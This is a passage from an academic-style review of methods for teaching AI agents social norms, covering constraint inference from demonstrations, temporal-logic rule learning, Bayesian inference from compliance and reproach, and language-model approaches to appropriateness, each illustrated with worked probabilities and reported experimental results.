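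The program stops adding bans when another one would bring the predicted trajectories only slightly closer to the recorded ones. It measures the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which falls by ln(1/(1 − p)) when a ban removes a share p of the predicted trajectories. Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a share of about 9.5%. They chose this measure because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations. But this means the program bans the lawn after seeing just one walker stay on the path, although 70% of walkers would have done so anyway. With ten walkers, the chance that all of them would stay on the path without a rule falls to 2.8%. More demonstrations help only because they make it more likely that someone walks on the lawn, which rules out the ban.

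Scobee and Sastry tested the program on a 9 × 9 grid, where simulated agents took short routes from one corner to another under several constraints. From 100 demonstrations, the program correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which almost no agent would have done anyway.

They also used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The program found an obstacle in the middle, but it also banned three squares that were free. Chance could explain such errors, since a square that one walker in ten would normally use had a 19% chance of staying empty if each volunteer walked once.

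The method does not distinguish norms from physical limits such as obstacles. Scobee and Sastry illustrate this with a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit, or 4 m/s² because of its engine. The learner finds both limits, but only the speed limit is a norm. To learn only norms, it needs a model that already accounts for everything the person was physically unable to do.

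### Errors in the reward become rules

The inference also depends on the 30%, which comes from the reward. Suppose the lawn is muddy and only 5% of walkers would cross it, but the reward leaves out mud. There is a 60% chance that none of ten walkers crosses. If none does, the learner adds a ban with the same factor of 35. With a hundred walkers, at least one would almost certainly cross, which would correct the error. But if the mud is so deep that nobody crosses, a hundred walkers raise the factor to about 3 × 10¹⁵, and the learner becomes more certain of a rule that does not exist. In the supermarket, a reward that only counts distance would lead the learner to treat any aisle that shoppers avoid out of taste as forbidden.

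Scobee and Sastry obtained their reward for the obstacle test by recording people on the same floor without the obstacle. Norms rarely allow such a comparison, because researchers can't record a community's shoppers before they had norms. The learner can't separate the reward from the rules using only recordings of constrained behavior, because a reward with a huge penalty for stepping on grass predicts the same walks as a ban. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists known rewards among the assumptions of this formulation. Most of the evidence for learning both the reward and the rules therefore comes from experiments in which the learner received one of them or learned it from separate data.

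### One breach is enough to lose the rule

The survey's other assumption is that no demonstration violates the constraints. If an eleventh walker runs across the lawn to help a child who has fallen, the trajectory has probability zero under the ban, so the learner rejects the ban. It cannot record that the walker broke the rule for a good reason. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs violation-free demonstrations and suggest relaxing this requirement.

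One way would be to let forbidden trajectories keep some of their weight, say a fifth. If nine walkers stay on the path and one crosses, the observations are about three times as probable under this softer rule as under no rule. But cutting a weight to a fifth is the same as subtracting ln 5 ≈ 1.6 from the reward. The rule becomes a fixed penalty, and the learner does not distinguish someone who crossed to rescue a child from someone who was late for lunch.

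An agent that acts on a hard rule has a similar problem. Scobee and Sastry represent a ban by deleting the forbidden actions from the model, so a robot planning in that model has no route to the injured child across the grass. It also can't learn duties this way, because a ban removes an action a shopper might take at one moment, while a duty such as taking a basket must be done at some point in the visit. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little do learn obligatory and permitted actions from demonstrations.

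### Rules with logical structure

A list of forbidden squares is hard to read and does not help in another park. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (2023), Baert, Leroux and Simoens express the learned norms as a logic program, which is easier to interpret and transfers to similar environments. In a 2023 workshop paper, they observe that methods that scale to complex problems lose the interpretability of methods that list forbidden states or extract logical rules from the list. They also present a way to obtain readable constraints when the state has many dimensions. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023), they also for this purpose use decision trees trained only on examples of acceptable behavior.

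Cho, Jang and Park (2025) object in *ILCL* that such methods usually produce conditions that hold at all times, such as x < 3, or conditions for one particular time step. The norm "pay before leaving" has neither form because it depends on what the customer did earlier.

### Learning temporal rules under a known reward

ILCL stands for inverse logic-constraint learning. It combines a search for temporal formulas with a robot that tries to earn as much reward as possible under the current formula. The researchers supply the reward and a set of violation-free demonstrations, and the program repeats two steps:

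1. A genetic algorithm looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and as many as possible of the robot's earlier trajectories violate. It penalizes long formulas.
2. Reinforcement learning trains the robot to maximize the reward while satisfying the new formula. The robot's new trajectories go into the collection for the next search.

Without the rule about payment, a simulated shopper would take the groceries straight to the exit. Real shoppers pay first, so the search has to find a formula that separates their behavior from the simulated shoppers' behavior. The simulated shoppers supply the examples of violations that Bolt requires, and they are more informative than the random agent of Kasenberg and Scheutz because they show what someone with the same goal would do if the rule did not exist.

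The formulas are in truncated linear temporal logic, which is interpreted over finite sequences and, like STL, uses inequalities over measured quantities. As in the product MDP, an automaton runs alongside the environment and tracks the history that some rules depend on. The training signal combines a fixed penalty for violating the formula with a penalty for how badly the run violates it, and spreads the total evenly over the run's steps.

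Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on four simulated tasks. The last column of the table gives the share of runs in new environments that broke the true rule, for one example of a learned formula. They counted only runs that satisfied the learned formula, so the figures measure the formula and not how well the robot followed it.

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | Runs breaking the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
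| Navigation A | Always avoid red areas, and avoid blue ones until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% |
| Navigation B | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | 18.5% |
| Wiping | Press on the surface between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | 0% |
| Peg in a shallow hole | Keep the peg against the hole once it tilts, and against the gripper until it is in | 100 | 11.2% |

For navigation A, the true formula requires both G(far from *red*) and (far from *blue*) U *green*. ILCL found (G(far from *red*) ∧ far from *blue*) U *green*. Apart from slightly different distances, the two agree for any robot that starts outside the green area, because G ("always") must then hold at the first step, which covers the entire run. A robot that starts in the green area satisfies the learned formula immediately, so the ban on red no longer applies. Someone reading the formula can notice this error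 and fix it by moving a bracket.

Getting robots to follow the formula was harder than finding it. When Cho and colleagues trained robots in new environments, those in the peg task broke the true rule in 63.3% of all runs. Most violations were small, but a single step out of place counted as a violation of the whole run. Cho and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the training method, which subtracts a penalty for violations, scaled by an adjustable weight, from the reward. A robot can therefore still break the rule when the reward is high enough. The competing methods did worse, with violation rates above 85.9% in all but one of the transfer tests. A real robot arm did insert pegs into holes tilted at −25°, 60° and 90°, after four hours of training for each.

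These rules concern colored areas, contact forces and pegs, and no community expects anyone to follow them. Every method also received the features that the true rule refers to, so ILCL did not have to discover which features matter. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (Borys and Stepanova, 2026) also extracts logical rules from demonstrations, but to describe how the task itself is organized.

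### Switching between two policies

In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) train one policy for the goal and another for the limits. A third component selects which policy controls the agent at each step. The work appeared in 2019 under the title *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*.

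The test was the video game Pac-Man. A player earns 10 points for each dot, 500 for eating all of them and 200 for eating a ghost, which is possible for a short time after swallowing a capsule. Colliding with a ghost at any other time ends the game and deducts 500 points, and every step deducts 1. The norm was not to eat ghosts. The agent had to learn this norm from 100 demonstrations by a program that avoided eating ghosts and made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error.

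IRL turned the demonstrations into a reward with one weight for each of four events. Noothigattu and colleagues then scaled these weights to about the same total size as those of the game:

| | Dot | Winning | Eating a ghost | Losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game's reward | +10 | +500 | +200 | −500 |
| Learned reward, scaled | +3 | +53 | −930 | −225 |

The norm-following policy, trained on the learned reward, ate 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,269 points on average, out of a possible 1,370 without eating ghosts. The goal-seeking policy, trained on the game's own reward, scored 1,676 of a possible 2,170. The norm could still be learned despite the 3% of random moves, because a ghost eaten by accident only changes an average. In Scobee and Sastry's method, one such accident would have ruled out a ban on eating ghosts.

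The component that chooses between the policies is a contextual bandit, a program that learns which of several options pays best in which circumstances. It scores each choice by

λ · (learned reward) + (1 − λ) · (game's reward)

where both rewards include what the agent can expect to earn later. A person sets λ between 0 and 1. At moderate values, the bandit learned to use the goal-seeking policy until Pac-Man swallowed a capsule, then the norm-following policy while ghosts were edible, and then the goal-seeking policy again. It pursued points freely whenever it had no opportunity to break the norm. It could learn this easily, because the only feature it used to choose was the distance to the nearest edible ghost.

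The average number of ghosts eaten per game fell abruptly as λ rose. The agent ate many ghosts up to λ = 0.215 and almost none above 0.22. The weights explain most of this. Eating one ghost adds 200(1 − λ) to the score and subtracts 930λ. These amounts balance at λ ≈ 0.18, and expected later rewards probably account for the gap between that value and the observed threshold. Whether the agent keeps the norm thus depends on the relative size of a reward and a penalty, which is what Arnold and colleagues criticized in learned rewards. Unlike a hard ban, the system permits exceptions, but it makes them when breaking the norm raises the score, whether or not they are justified.

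Noothigattu and colleagues consider the system transparent because an observer can see which policy is in control at each moment. This shows when the agent is being careful, but not what rule it is following. In Pac-Man, an observer can read the rule from the learned weights because there are only four. The norm-following policy also reflects more than the norm, since its reward includes dots and winning. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* cautions against calling it the "ethical policy".

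Neufeld and colleagues also use normative supervisors and restraining bolts to keep reward-seeking agents within norms, but designers supply those norms instead of having the agent learn them.

### Teaching the limits

Watching ten people stay on a path doesn't show whether the lawn is forbidden or just muddy, but a person who says "not that way" settles the question. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) reports that people teaching norms to a simulated robot both told it what to do and evaluated what it had done, choosing between the two based on how competent the robot seemed and how well it was learning. The robot stored the norms for each context as a reward function and updated it from both kinds of feedback.

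In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested an algorithm of this kind with simulated teachers. The robot moved on a 5 × 10 grid with cells of five colors and had to reach a cell of one color while avoiding forbidden ones. It learned a reward for each color. When the teacher named the correct action, the algorithm changed the rewards to make that action more probable. When the teacher graded the robot's action instead, the algorithm made that action more probable if the grade was positive and less probable if it was negative, by an amount that depended on the grade.

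The results depended on how the simulated teacher graded the robot. When the teacher graded the long-term consequences of the robot's current behavior, farsighted robots, which gave weight to distant rewards, reached the goal but broke many norms, while shortsighted robots broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. When the teacher judged only the latest move and penalized any immediate violation, farsighted robots learned to reach the goal while breaking few norms. Hsiung and colleagues found that a mix of 70% instructions and 30% grades gave the best compromise. More instructions tended to reduce violations, and more grades tended to help robots reach the goal.

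The algorithm stores the goal and the norms in the same reward function, so the robot could in principle violate a norm to reach the goal. It also rewards each color regardless of what happened earlier, so the robot could not learn to enter a room only after knocking. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* reports that letting teachers approve or forbid whole rooms, instead of correcting individual moves, improved the robot's speed and performance. Each simulated teacher had one fixed idea of proper behavior, but Hsiung and colleagues point out that real people often disagree about norms, and suggest that a robot might have to ask them to resolve the disagreement.

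## The case for inferring shared social rules from compliance and sanction

When everybody avoids a lawn, an observer cannot tell from recordings whether it is muddy or forbidden. If somebody crosses it, people who hold a rule against crossing may reproach them, while people who just dislike mud have no reason to. Researchers who treat norms as shared by a group therefore look for people with different aims behaving alike, and for blame or punishment of those who deviate.

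Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, describe a traveler in a foreign cafeteria. One customer carries her tray to a rack at the far end of the room, perhaps because of a rule or perhaps only because she likes returning trays. Another leaves his tray on the table, which makes a rule less likely. Then a third customer scolds him, and a rule seems likely again. The traveler can combine evidence about a norm from all the customers because it applies to everyone in the room, whereas one customer's desires reveal little about another's.

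### From reproaches back to rules

In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013) start from sanctions to infer norms. They assume that others punish violations by fining, shouting at or refusing to deal with the offender. Their program uses association rule mining, a technique that retailers use to find products that customers often buy together. An agent in a simulated park records what the others do and looks for sequences of events that often occur just before one agent punishes another. If littering precedes most punishments, a ban on littering becomes a candidate norm. The agent checks each candidate before accepting it, and later drops norms that no longer seem to hold.

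Obligations are harder to find this way, because the reproach is for something a person did not do. Suppose waiters shout at diners who order, eat, pay and leave, but not at those who order, eat, pay, tip and leave. An agent can find sequences that the visits with shouting have in common, such as "pay, leave", and then search the other visits for sequences that contain the same events and at least one more. The extra event here is the tip, so tipping becomes a candidate obligation. If every diner who tips also says goodbye, saying goodbye is an equally good candidate, and the agent has to ask somebody which of the two is the rule.

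The learner must also recognize a reproach, which Savarimuthu and colleagues assume it can do from earlier experience. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues, 2015) points out a more basic limit of their method, which is that there are few sanctions to learn from where most agents comply. An alternative is to look for places that agents always visit or always avoid on the way to their goals, but this fails once some agents violate the norms.

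### Odds for every candidate norm

Cranefield and colleagues use both kinds of evidence. They published the full method under the same title in 2016. The learner watches agents travel through a network of places, each from a starting point to a destination. It assumes that it knows the agents' plan library, meaning all the routes they could take. For each candidate norm, it keeps the odds that this norm exists rather than no norm at all. The candidates come from a small part of LTL:

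- eventually(n) and never(n): the journey must include place n, or must not.
- next(c, n) and not next(c, n): the step after c must lead to n, or must not.
- eventually(c, n) and never(c, n): after c, the journey must reach n at some point, or must not.

None of these forms can express a rule that one place must be visited before another, unless the later place ends the journey. For "pay before leaving", eventually(*till*) is enough because a shopper's journey ends when she leaves.

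Cranefield and colleagues use odds because the candidates are not mutually exclusive. For example, if the only ways on from a are through b and c, a ban on going to b has the same effect as a duty to go to c. Each journey changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(route | norm) / P(route | no norm) × P(reproaches | norm) / P(reproaches | no norm)

Suppose four equally popular routes lead through the supermarket and two of them pass the till. The candidate norm is eventually(*till*), with initial odds of 0.5. The learner assumes that 30% of shoppers ignore norms and choose among all four routes, while the rest choose between the two that comply. It also assumes that others notice 99% of violations and reproach 99% of those they notice, and that each step carries a 1% chance of a reproach unrelated to any norm. These rates all come from the experiments of Cranefield and colleagues.

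A shopper takes a route past the till, and nobody reproaches her. The probability of her route is 0.7 × ½ + 0.3 × ¼ = 0.425 if the norm exists and 0.25 if it does not. Her route therefore raises the odds that the norm exists by a factor of 1.7, from 0.5 to 0.85. The lack of reproach does not change the odds, because someone who has broken no rule is equally likely to go unreproached whether or not the norm exists.

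The next shopper skips the till, and a clerk shouts at him at the exit. The probability of his route is 0.3 × ¼ = 0.075 under the norm and 0.25 without it, which multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.3. The probability of the shout is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98 under the norm and 0.01 without it, which multiplies the odds by 98. The odds are now 0.85 × 0.3 × 98 ≈ 25.

The factors depend heavily on how many people the learner expects to ignore norms:

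| Observation | Factor if 1% ignore norms | Factor if 30% ignore norms |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the till, no reproach | 1.99 | 1.7 |
| Skips the till, reproach | 0.98 | 29 |
| Skips the till, no reproach | 0.0002 | 0.006 |

If the learner expects nearly everyone to comply, seeing a reproached theft barely changes its belief in the norm, because the theft counts against the norm about as strongly as the reproach counts for it. An unpunished theft is very strong evidence against the norm in both columns because the learner assumes that almost every violation draws a reproach. If only a quarter of violations did, the factor in the last row would be 0.225 when 30% of shoppers ignore norms.

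The test used a random network of 35 places with seven real norms, which the learner had to pick out from 1,932 candidates. Different norms can permit the same journeys, so Cranefield and colleagues scored the learner on journeys instead of counting correct norms. The learner planned its own journeys under the 18 candidates with the highest odds. Precision is the share of these journeys that obeyed the real norms, and recall is the share of permitted journeys that the learned norms also allowed. After 20 observations, with 1% of agents ignoring the norms, precision was 65% and recall 96%. With 30% ignoring them, precision was 67% and recall 85%. Even when every agent ignored the norms, precision was 57% and recall 74%, with the help of the reproaches.

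Sanction mining did much worse, with a precision of 45% and a recall of 5% at the lowest violation rate, and both fell to zero when most agents ignored the norms. The method that looks for places agents always visit or avoid scored zero from the fifth observation on. Cranefield and colleagues explain that the competing methods inferred so many norms that they ruled out nearly every journey. That fits the second method, which returned 25 to 30 norms, but sanction mining returned no more than 18. The real norms also all belonged to the Bayesian learner's six forms, which Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge may have disadvantaged the other methods. The Bayesian learner's precision was about 65%, so about a third of its own journeys would still have broken a norm.

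### Norms too complex to list

A learner can list every candidate norm only if the language is small. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar, a set of rules for building norms out of parts. Since conditions can contain further conditions, the grammar generates infinitely many norms. Each grammar rule has a probability, so the grammar also determines how plausible each norm is before any observation. "No norm" gets half of the probability, and longer conditions are less probable than shorter ones.

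Their example is a robot arm that clears blocks of various colors and shapes out of part of a workspace with three zones. The hidden norm had two parts. If the robot had just put a red block in zone 1, the next block had to go in zone 2, but square blocks were also allowed in zone 3. The learner searches for such norms in three steps:

1. It builds a random norm from the grammar.
2. It picks a random part of that norm and replaces it with a newly built part of the same type.
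3. It compares how well the two versions explain the observations, taking into account how plausible each was beforehand. A better version usually replaces the old one, and a worse version sometimes does.

The learner repeats steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. In the long run, it should spend time on each norm in proportion to the norm's probability.

A norm explains the observations well if it leaves the robot few options and the robot consistently chooses among them. Without a norm, the robot can put a block in any of the three zones, so each choice has a probability of 1/3. After the robot puts a red block in zone 1, the hidden norm allows a triangular block only in zone 2, so that placement is three times as probable with the norm as without it. A square block can still go in two zones, so placing it in either one is only 1.5 times as probable. This task has no sanctions, so all the evidence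 comes from compliance.

Cranefield and Dhiman had the robot ignore the norm in 0 to 55% of runs and told the learner the rate. At rates up to 25%, the most probable norm was the true one or an equivalent. Above that, "no norm" sometimes scored higher. An agent that followed the norm the search spent the most time on had 77–98% precision and 88–98% recall. These results come from tests with a single hidden norm and three trials at each rate.

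The search also did not converge as the theory requires. A standard measure of disagreement among ten searches with different starting points rose from 1.05 to 1.24, when it should have fallen toward 1. The time the searches spent on each norm is therefore a poor estimate of its probability, although they were still a good way of finding norms.

### Learning inside the group

These learners watch from outside, and the agents they watch do not respond to one another. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) make the learner a member of the community. They use a Markov game, an MDP in which several agents act simultaneously, each with its own reward. The agents collect apples, which regrow faster where more apples remain. A river becomes polluted over time, which slows regrowth, and agents have to spend effort to clean it. Each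 agent has a territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

Every agent assumes that the group shares one set of norms, without knowing what they are. More precisely, it assigns a probability to each possible norm, where a norm counts as real if the whole population complies with it at least a share 1 − ε of the time. Breaking a norm also has a cost for the agent itself. Its adjusted reward for a step is

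R′ = R − Σ_ν P(ν) · C(ν) · ν(h)

where R is the ordinary reward, P(ν) is the probability the agent gives to norm ν, C(ν) is the cost of breaking it, and ν(h) is 1 if the agent's history h breaks the norm and 0 if not. The reward R differs from agent to agent, while the norms are the same for everyone.

A prohibition consists of a set of actions and a result they must not bring about, such as moving onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps. In STL, that would be G(*polluted* → F[0,20] *cleaned*). An agent normally collects apples while respecting the prohibitions. When something triggers an obligation, the agent stops collecting and plans to reach the goal, handling multiple obligations in order.

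To infer norms, an agent calculates how valuable each action would be to another agent under a given norm, and assumes that more valuable actions are exponentially more probable. Suppose taking a neighbor's apple is worth 2 and walking past is worth 0. Without a norm, the probability of walking past is 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12. If a norm against taking the apple lowers the value of doing so by 5, to −3, the probability of walking past is 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95. Each agent that leaves the apple therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by about 8, and each agent that takes it divides them by about 19. A single breach doesn't eliminate the norm, whereas in Scobee and Sastry's method it does.

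Two simplifications make the calculation manageable. Each agent assumes that the others already know the norms for certain, so it does not have to work out what they believe. It also tests each candidate norm as if it were the only one, because considering every combination would take too long.

### What newcomers learned, forgot and invented

Oldenburg and Tan first added one newcomer to three experienced agents who followed five norms. The newcomer considered 68 candidate norms and saw no sanctions. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions. The exception was the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The newcomer gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4 at the end, because farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed, which it took as evidence that the duty did not exist.

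The newcomer also inferred many norms that nobody held. It accepted a norm once its probability reached 0.95. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, or about four of thirteen. When only one real norm was in force, 6% of the accepted norms were real. One false norm banned moving while the river was more than 55% polluted, which nobody had done because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. Others were variants of real norms with a slightly different threshold. The newcomer accepted these duplicates because it tested each candidate alone, without checking whether one norm already explained the apparent evidence for another.

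Groups that followed all five norms collected more apples in total than groups without norms, and fewer of their orchards dried up. Most of the gain seems to have come from the duty to clean the river. The limits on picking apples had little effect, possibly because nobody ate the apples saved for later.

The next experiment tested whether norms survive when the population changes. It had six agents, two in each role, and three of them knew the norms at the start. When an agent died, a newcomer with the same role and no knowledge of the norms replaced it. The ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations did not reliably survive when agents lived for 600 steps, twice as long as a newcomer needed to learn most of them in the first experiment.

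Oldenburg and Tan give two reasons why the whole group ended up forgetting duties that half of it had known. An obligation that applies to one role can be observed only in agents with that role, so a young cleaner had only one older cleaner to learn from. Agents also randomly reselected which norms to follow every ten steps, in proportion to the probability they gave each norm. An agent halfway to the river could therefore drop the duty to clean it and go back to picking apples, which left the others with less evidence that the duty existed.

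In the last experiment, three agents started without any norms, tried out candidate norms at random, and watched each other do the same. They came to agree on some norms without any punishment. The published curves cover only the five norms whose final probability was at least 0.95, so they show how agreement develops but not how often. Many of the norms were useless, because breaking a norm that an agent believes in lowers its utility whether or not the norm does any good.

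That cost also limits what the experiments show about stability. Oldenburg and Tan call a system of norms stable when the agents agree on it and none would gain by departing from it, and they note that a high enough violation cost guarantees this. Their agents already want to comply, so the experiments examine how a group maintains knowledge of its norms. Oldenburg and Tan leave open why selfish members would obey those norms, but they suggest adding sanctions, which would give agents both evidence of a norm and a reason to follow it.

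### Do people reason this way?

Tan and Ong had earlier tested a simpler model against the judgments of 200 people in the United States. Participants read two stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who sees this, either asks Bailey to return it or says nothing. In the other, Avery drops paper in the street in front of Darcy. Some participants estimated how likely the norm was, what the characters wanted, and how they would act with or without the norm. Tan and Ong put these estimates into their model and compared its conclusions about the norm with those of other participants, who had seen what the characters did.

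As the cafeteria example suggests, participants thought the norm less likely after the violation and more likely again after the reproach. The full model, in which a norm affects both what people want and what they do, correlated with their judgments at 0.94 for trays and 0.93 for littering.

The tray result is weaker than it looks, because a model with desires and no norms also reached 0.94. That model reached only 0.77 for littering, so the norm clearly mattered there. Tan and Ong also tried a version in which norms affect actions but not desires, and one in which they affect actions only through desires. The three versions ranked in exactly opposite orders for trays and littering. Tan and Ong suggest that people may differ in their intuitive theories of norms.

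In both stories, participants thought that a norm changes what people want. Oldenburg and Tan's agents don't allow for this, since each has a fixed reward and a separate penalty for violations. The stories had only one actor and one judge, and the norms were familiar. The stories support the idea that people treat a reproach as evidence of a norm, but don't test how people combine evidence from the behavior of many others.

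### When the group is divided

Suppose half of a village thinks it is wrong to take a neighbor's apples and the other half does not. With the numbers above, the odds of the norm are multiplied by 8 for each agent that walks past the apples and divided by 19 for each agent that takes one, so one of each multiplies the odds by 0.43. After ten such pairs, the odds have fallen to about 1/4,600 of their starting value. The learner concludes that there is no norm and takes apples, which offends half the village.

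Oldenburg and Tan's rules can refer to an agent's role, so the learner could in principle discover a norm that only cleaners follow. This requires members of the subgroup to look different from other agents, and two halves of a village that disagree about the rules for apples may look the same.

Reproaches are of limited help when people disagree about a norm. Suppose only half of the thefts in the supermarket draw a reproach, because some customers reject the norm of paying. A learner that expects a reproach for almost every theft multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 29 for each theft that draws one and by 0.006 for each theft that doesn't, so it again decides that there is no norm. If it expects a reproach for half of the thefts, the two factors are about 15 and 0.15. Together they more than double the odds, so the learner decides that the norm exists and that everyone holds it.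 Both conclusions are wrong, because none of the learner's candidates describes a group in which some people hold the norm and others reject it.

A single person can also mislead the learner. Cranefield and colleagues allow for reproaches that come from malice or personal values, but treat them as rare and unconnected. If one bad-tempered regular shouts at two people for reading magazines, the two shouts multiply the learner's odds that a ban exists by almost 10,000, even though they reflect one person's opinion. Cranefield and colleagues propose recording who does the reproaching and discounting those who often reproach agents with a good reputation.

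### When the learner does not know the alternatives

The Bayesian method also depends on the plan library. Cranefield and colleagues note that the library is sometimes public, as with bus routes and timetables. Where it isn't, they suggest the learner may have to assume others are like itself. A learner might think that half of all routes through the shop pass the till, when the layout sends 95% of shoppers that way regardless of any norm. Ten shoppers who pass the till would then raise its odds of a norm about a thousandfold, when the correct factor is about 1.7. Scobee and Sastry's learner makes the same mistake when its reward leaves out the mud.

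*Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield, 2020) looks for norms among states in GDELT, a large database of events taken from news reports. Nobody could list everything each government might have done, but a learner can instead fit a statistical model to the recorded sequences of events and use it as the "no norm" hypothesis. However, the governments in the records may already be following the norms. The model would then include the effects of those norms, and a norm that every state has always kept would look like an ordinary regularity.

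The learner also needs a list of candidate norms, or a grammar that generates them. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that language models could supply plausible candidates, or judge whether behavior complies with a norm written in ordinary English.

### Norms that nobody breaks

Sanction mining cannot detect a norm that everyone follows, since there are no violations to punish. Savarimuthu and colleagues' agent might even drop such a norm after learning it, because it would see no punishments in the park whether everyone followed the norm or the community had abandoned it.

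Evidence from compliance solves the problem only where people would be tempted to break the norm. Suppose that without a norm against undressing in a supermarket, one customer in a thousand would do it. A thousand fully dressed customers then raise the odds that the norm exists by a factor of at most 2.7. Breaking this norm would provoke a stronger reaction than breaking almost any other in the shop, but a camera could run for years without recording a violation or a reproach. A learner that took their absence to mean undressing is allowed would be badly wrong.

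## The case for leaving norms implicit in trained networks

A recording of a well-run supermarket shows nobody undressing, so it provides no evidence of whether undressing is forbidden. A language model would still be unlikely to conclude that it is allowed, because the text it learned from contains dress codes, police reports and jokes about public nudity. People also write about misconduct far more often than cameras record it. Some researchers therefore think that a network trained on enough human speech and behavior has already learned most norms, and that writing them as formulas is unnecessary and, for some norms, impossible.

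Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) set out a theory behind this view in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They use "appropriateness" to mean the shared sense of what to do, wear and say in a given setting. Among strangers, this sense consists of norms, which exist where people conventionally approve of a behavior or disapprove of its opposite.

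### Too many cases to list

Leibo and colleagues borrow a story from the philosopher Peter Railton. A canceled flight leaves Martha in Dallas overnight, and she stays with an old friend. She chooses some short stories to read and passes over her friend's diaries without a thought, though the diaries would interest her more. In the morning she helps herself to food from the fridge. Had she been stranded in Tokyo, where another old friend lives, she would have hesitated even to phone him, because she would not know how he might take it. A formula for using a host's belongings would have to distinguish diaries from food, and the friend in Dallas from the friend in Tokyo.

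According to the theory, what is appropriate depends on the situation, on people's roles and on their culture. With 20 kinds of situation, 10 roles and 50 cultures, a single act such as raising one's voice has 10,000 cases. Many norms are arbitrary, so a learner cannot work them out from their purpose. Some change quickly, and others have no agreed wording. For example, people can tell when someone stands too close in conversation but have no common rule for the distance.

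A weakness of the logical methods is that a designer has to choose the propositions. A language model instead receives a description in ordinary words, and any detail in it may turn out to matter.

The difficulty is smaller than the count of 10,000 suggests, because one general rule can settle most of those cases. A norm that people cannot put into words may still have a formula. For example, G (d ≥ 1), with a threshold learned for each setting, might describe conversational distance better than any speaker could. But a system still has to recognize the setting and decide which rule applies, and a trained network has a clearer advantage at that.

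### Acting on a norm that nobody wrote down

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. To predict what follows "she walked out without paying, and the clerk", it must make "shouted" more probable than "waved". The norm that shoppers must pay can exist entirely in such probabilities, which depend on millions or billions of numerical weights, without the network storing it as a sentence.

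Leibo and colleagues build a model of human decisions on this ability and apply the same ideas to AI. Their actor has a memory, a language model p, and a workspace that collects whatever text bears on the present moment. In one version, the language model answers three questions taken from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen:

1. What is going on here?
2. Who am I in this setting?
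3. How would someone like me act in it?

The first two answers go into the workspace, and the actor samples its action a from the language model:

a ~ p( · | observation, situation, person)

Suppose Alice's workspace records that she is hungry and likes apples, and that Bob has put an apple and a banana in front of her. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If her memory also supplies "It is forbidden to eat apples", the likely continuation becomes that she eats the banana. An explicit norm affects the action in the same way as any other sentence in the workspace. In the supermarket, nobody has to add a sentence stating the norm, because "a customer with a full basket" already makes "joins the queue for the till" a likely continuation.

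This procedure predicts what people do, which can differ from what they demand of one another. If three shoppers in ten ignored norms, as in one of Cranefield and colleagues' simulations, an agent that imitated the average shopper would ignore them three times in ten. The agent's answer to the question of what kind of person it is has to correct for this, for instance by casting it as a conscientious clerk. Leibo and colleagues also stress that appropriate conduct is not always good. People once considered slavery appropriate, and a network trained on the historical record learns that norm too.

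Leaving norms implicit helps solve an old puzzle about how to get a cleaning robot to throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray phones. In 2016, safety researchers considered this difficult and assumed that a designer would have to write a reward function for it. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model has already learned this distinction, so a designer can tell the robot to behave as a human janitor would. They expect such a system to fail by dropping out of its role, for example when a user persuades it to. They do not expect it to ignore side effects, as researchers feared reward-seeking agents would.

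### Judging cases in text and video

*NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models sometimes matched or beat ordinary people and moral philosophers at classifying, explaining or predicting moral judgments about written cases. In such tests, however, whoever wrote the case has already picked out most of the facts that matter.

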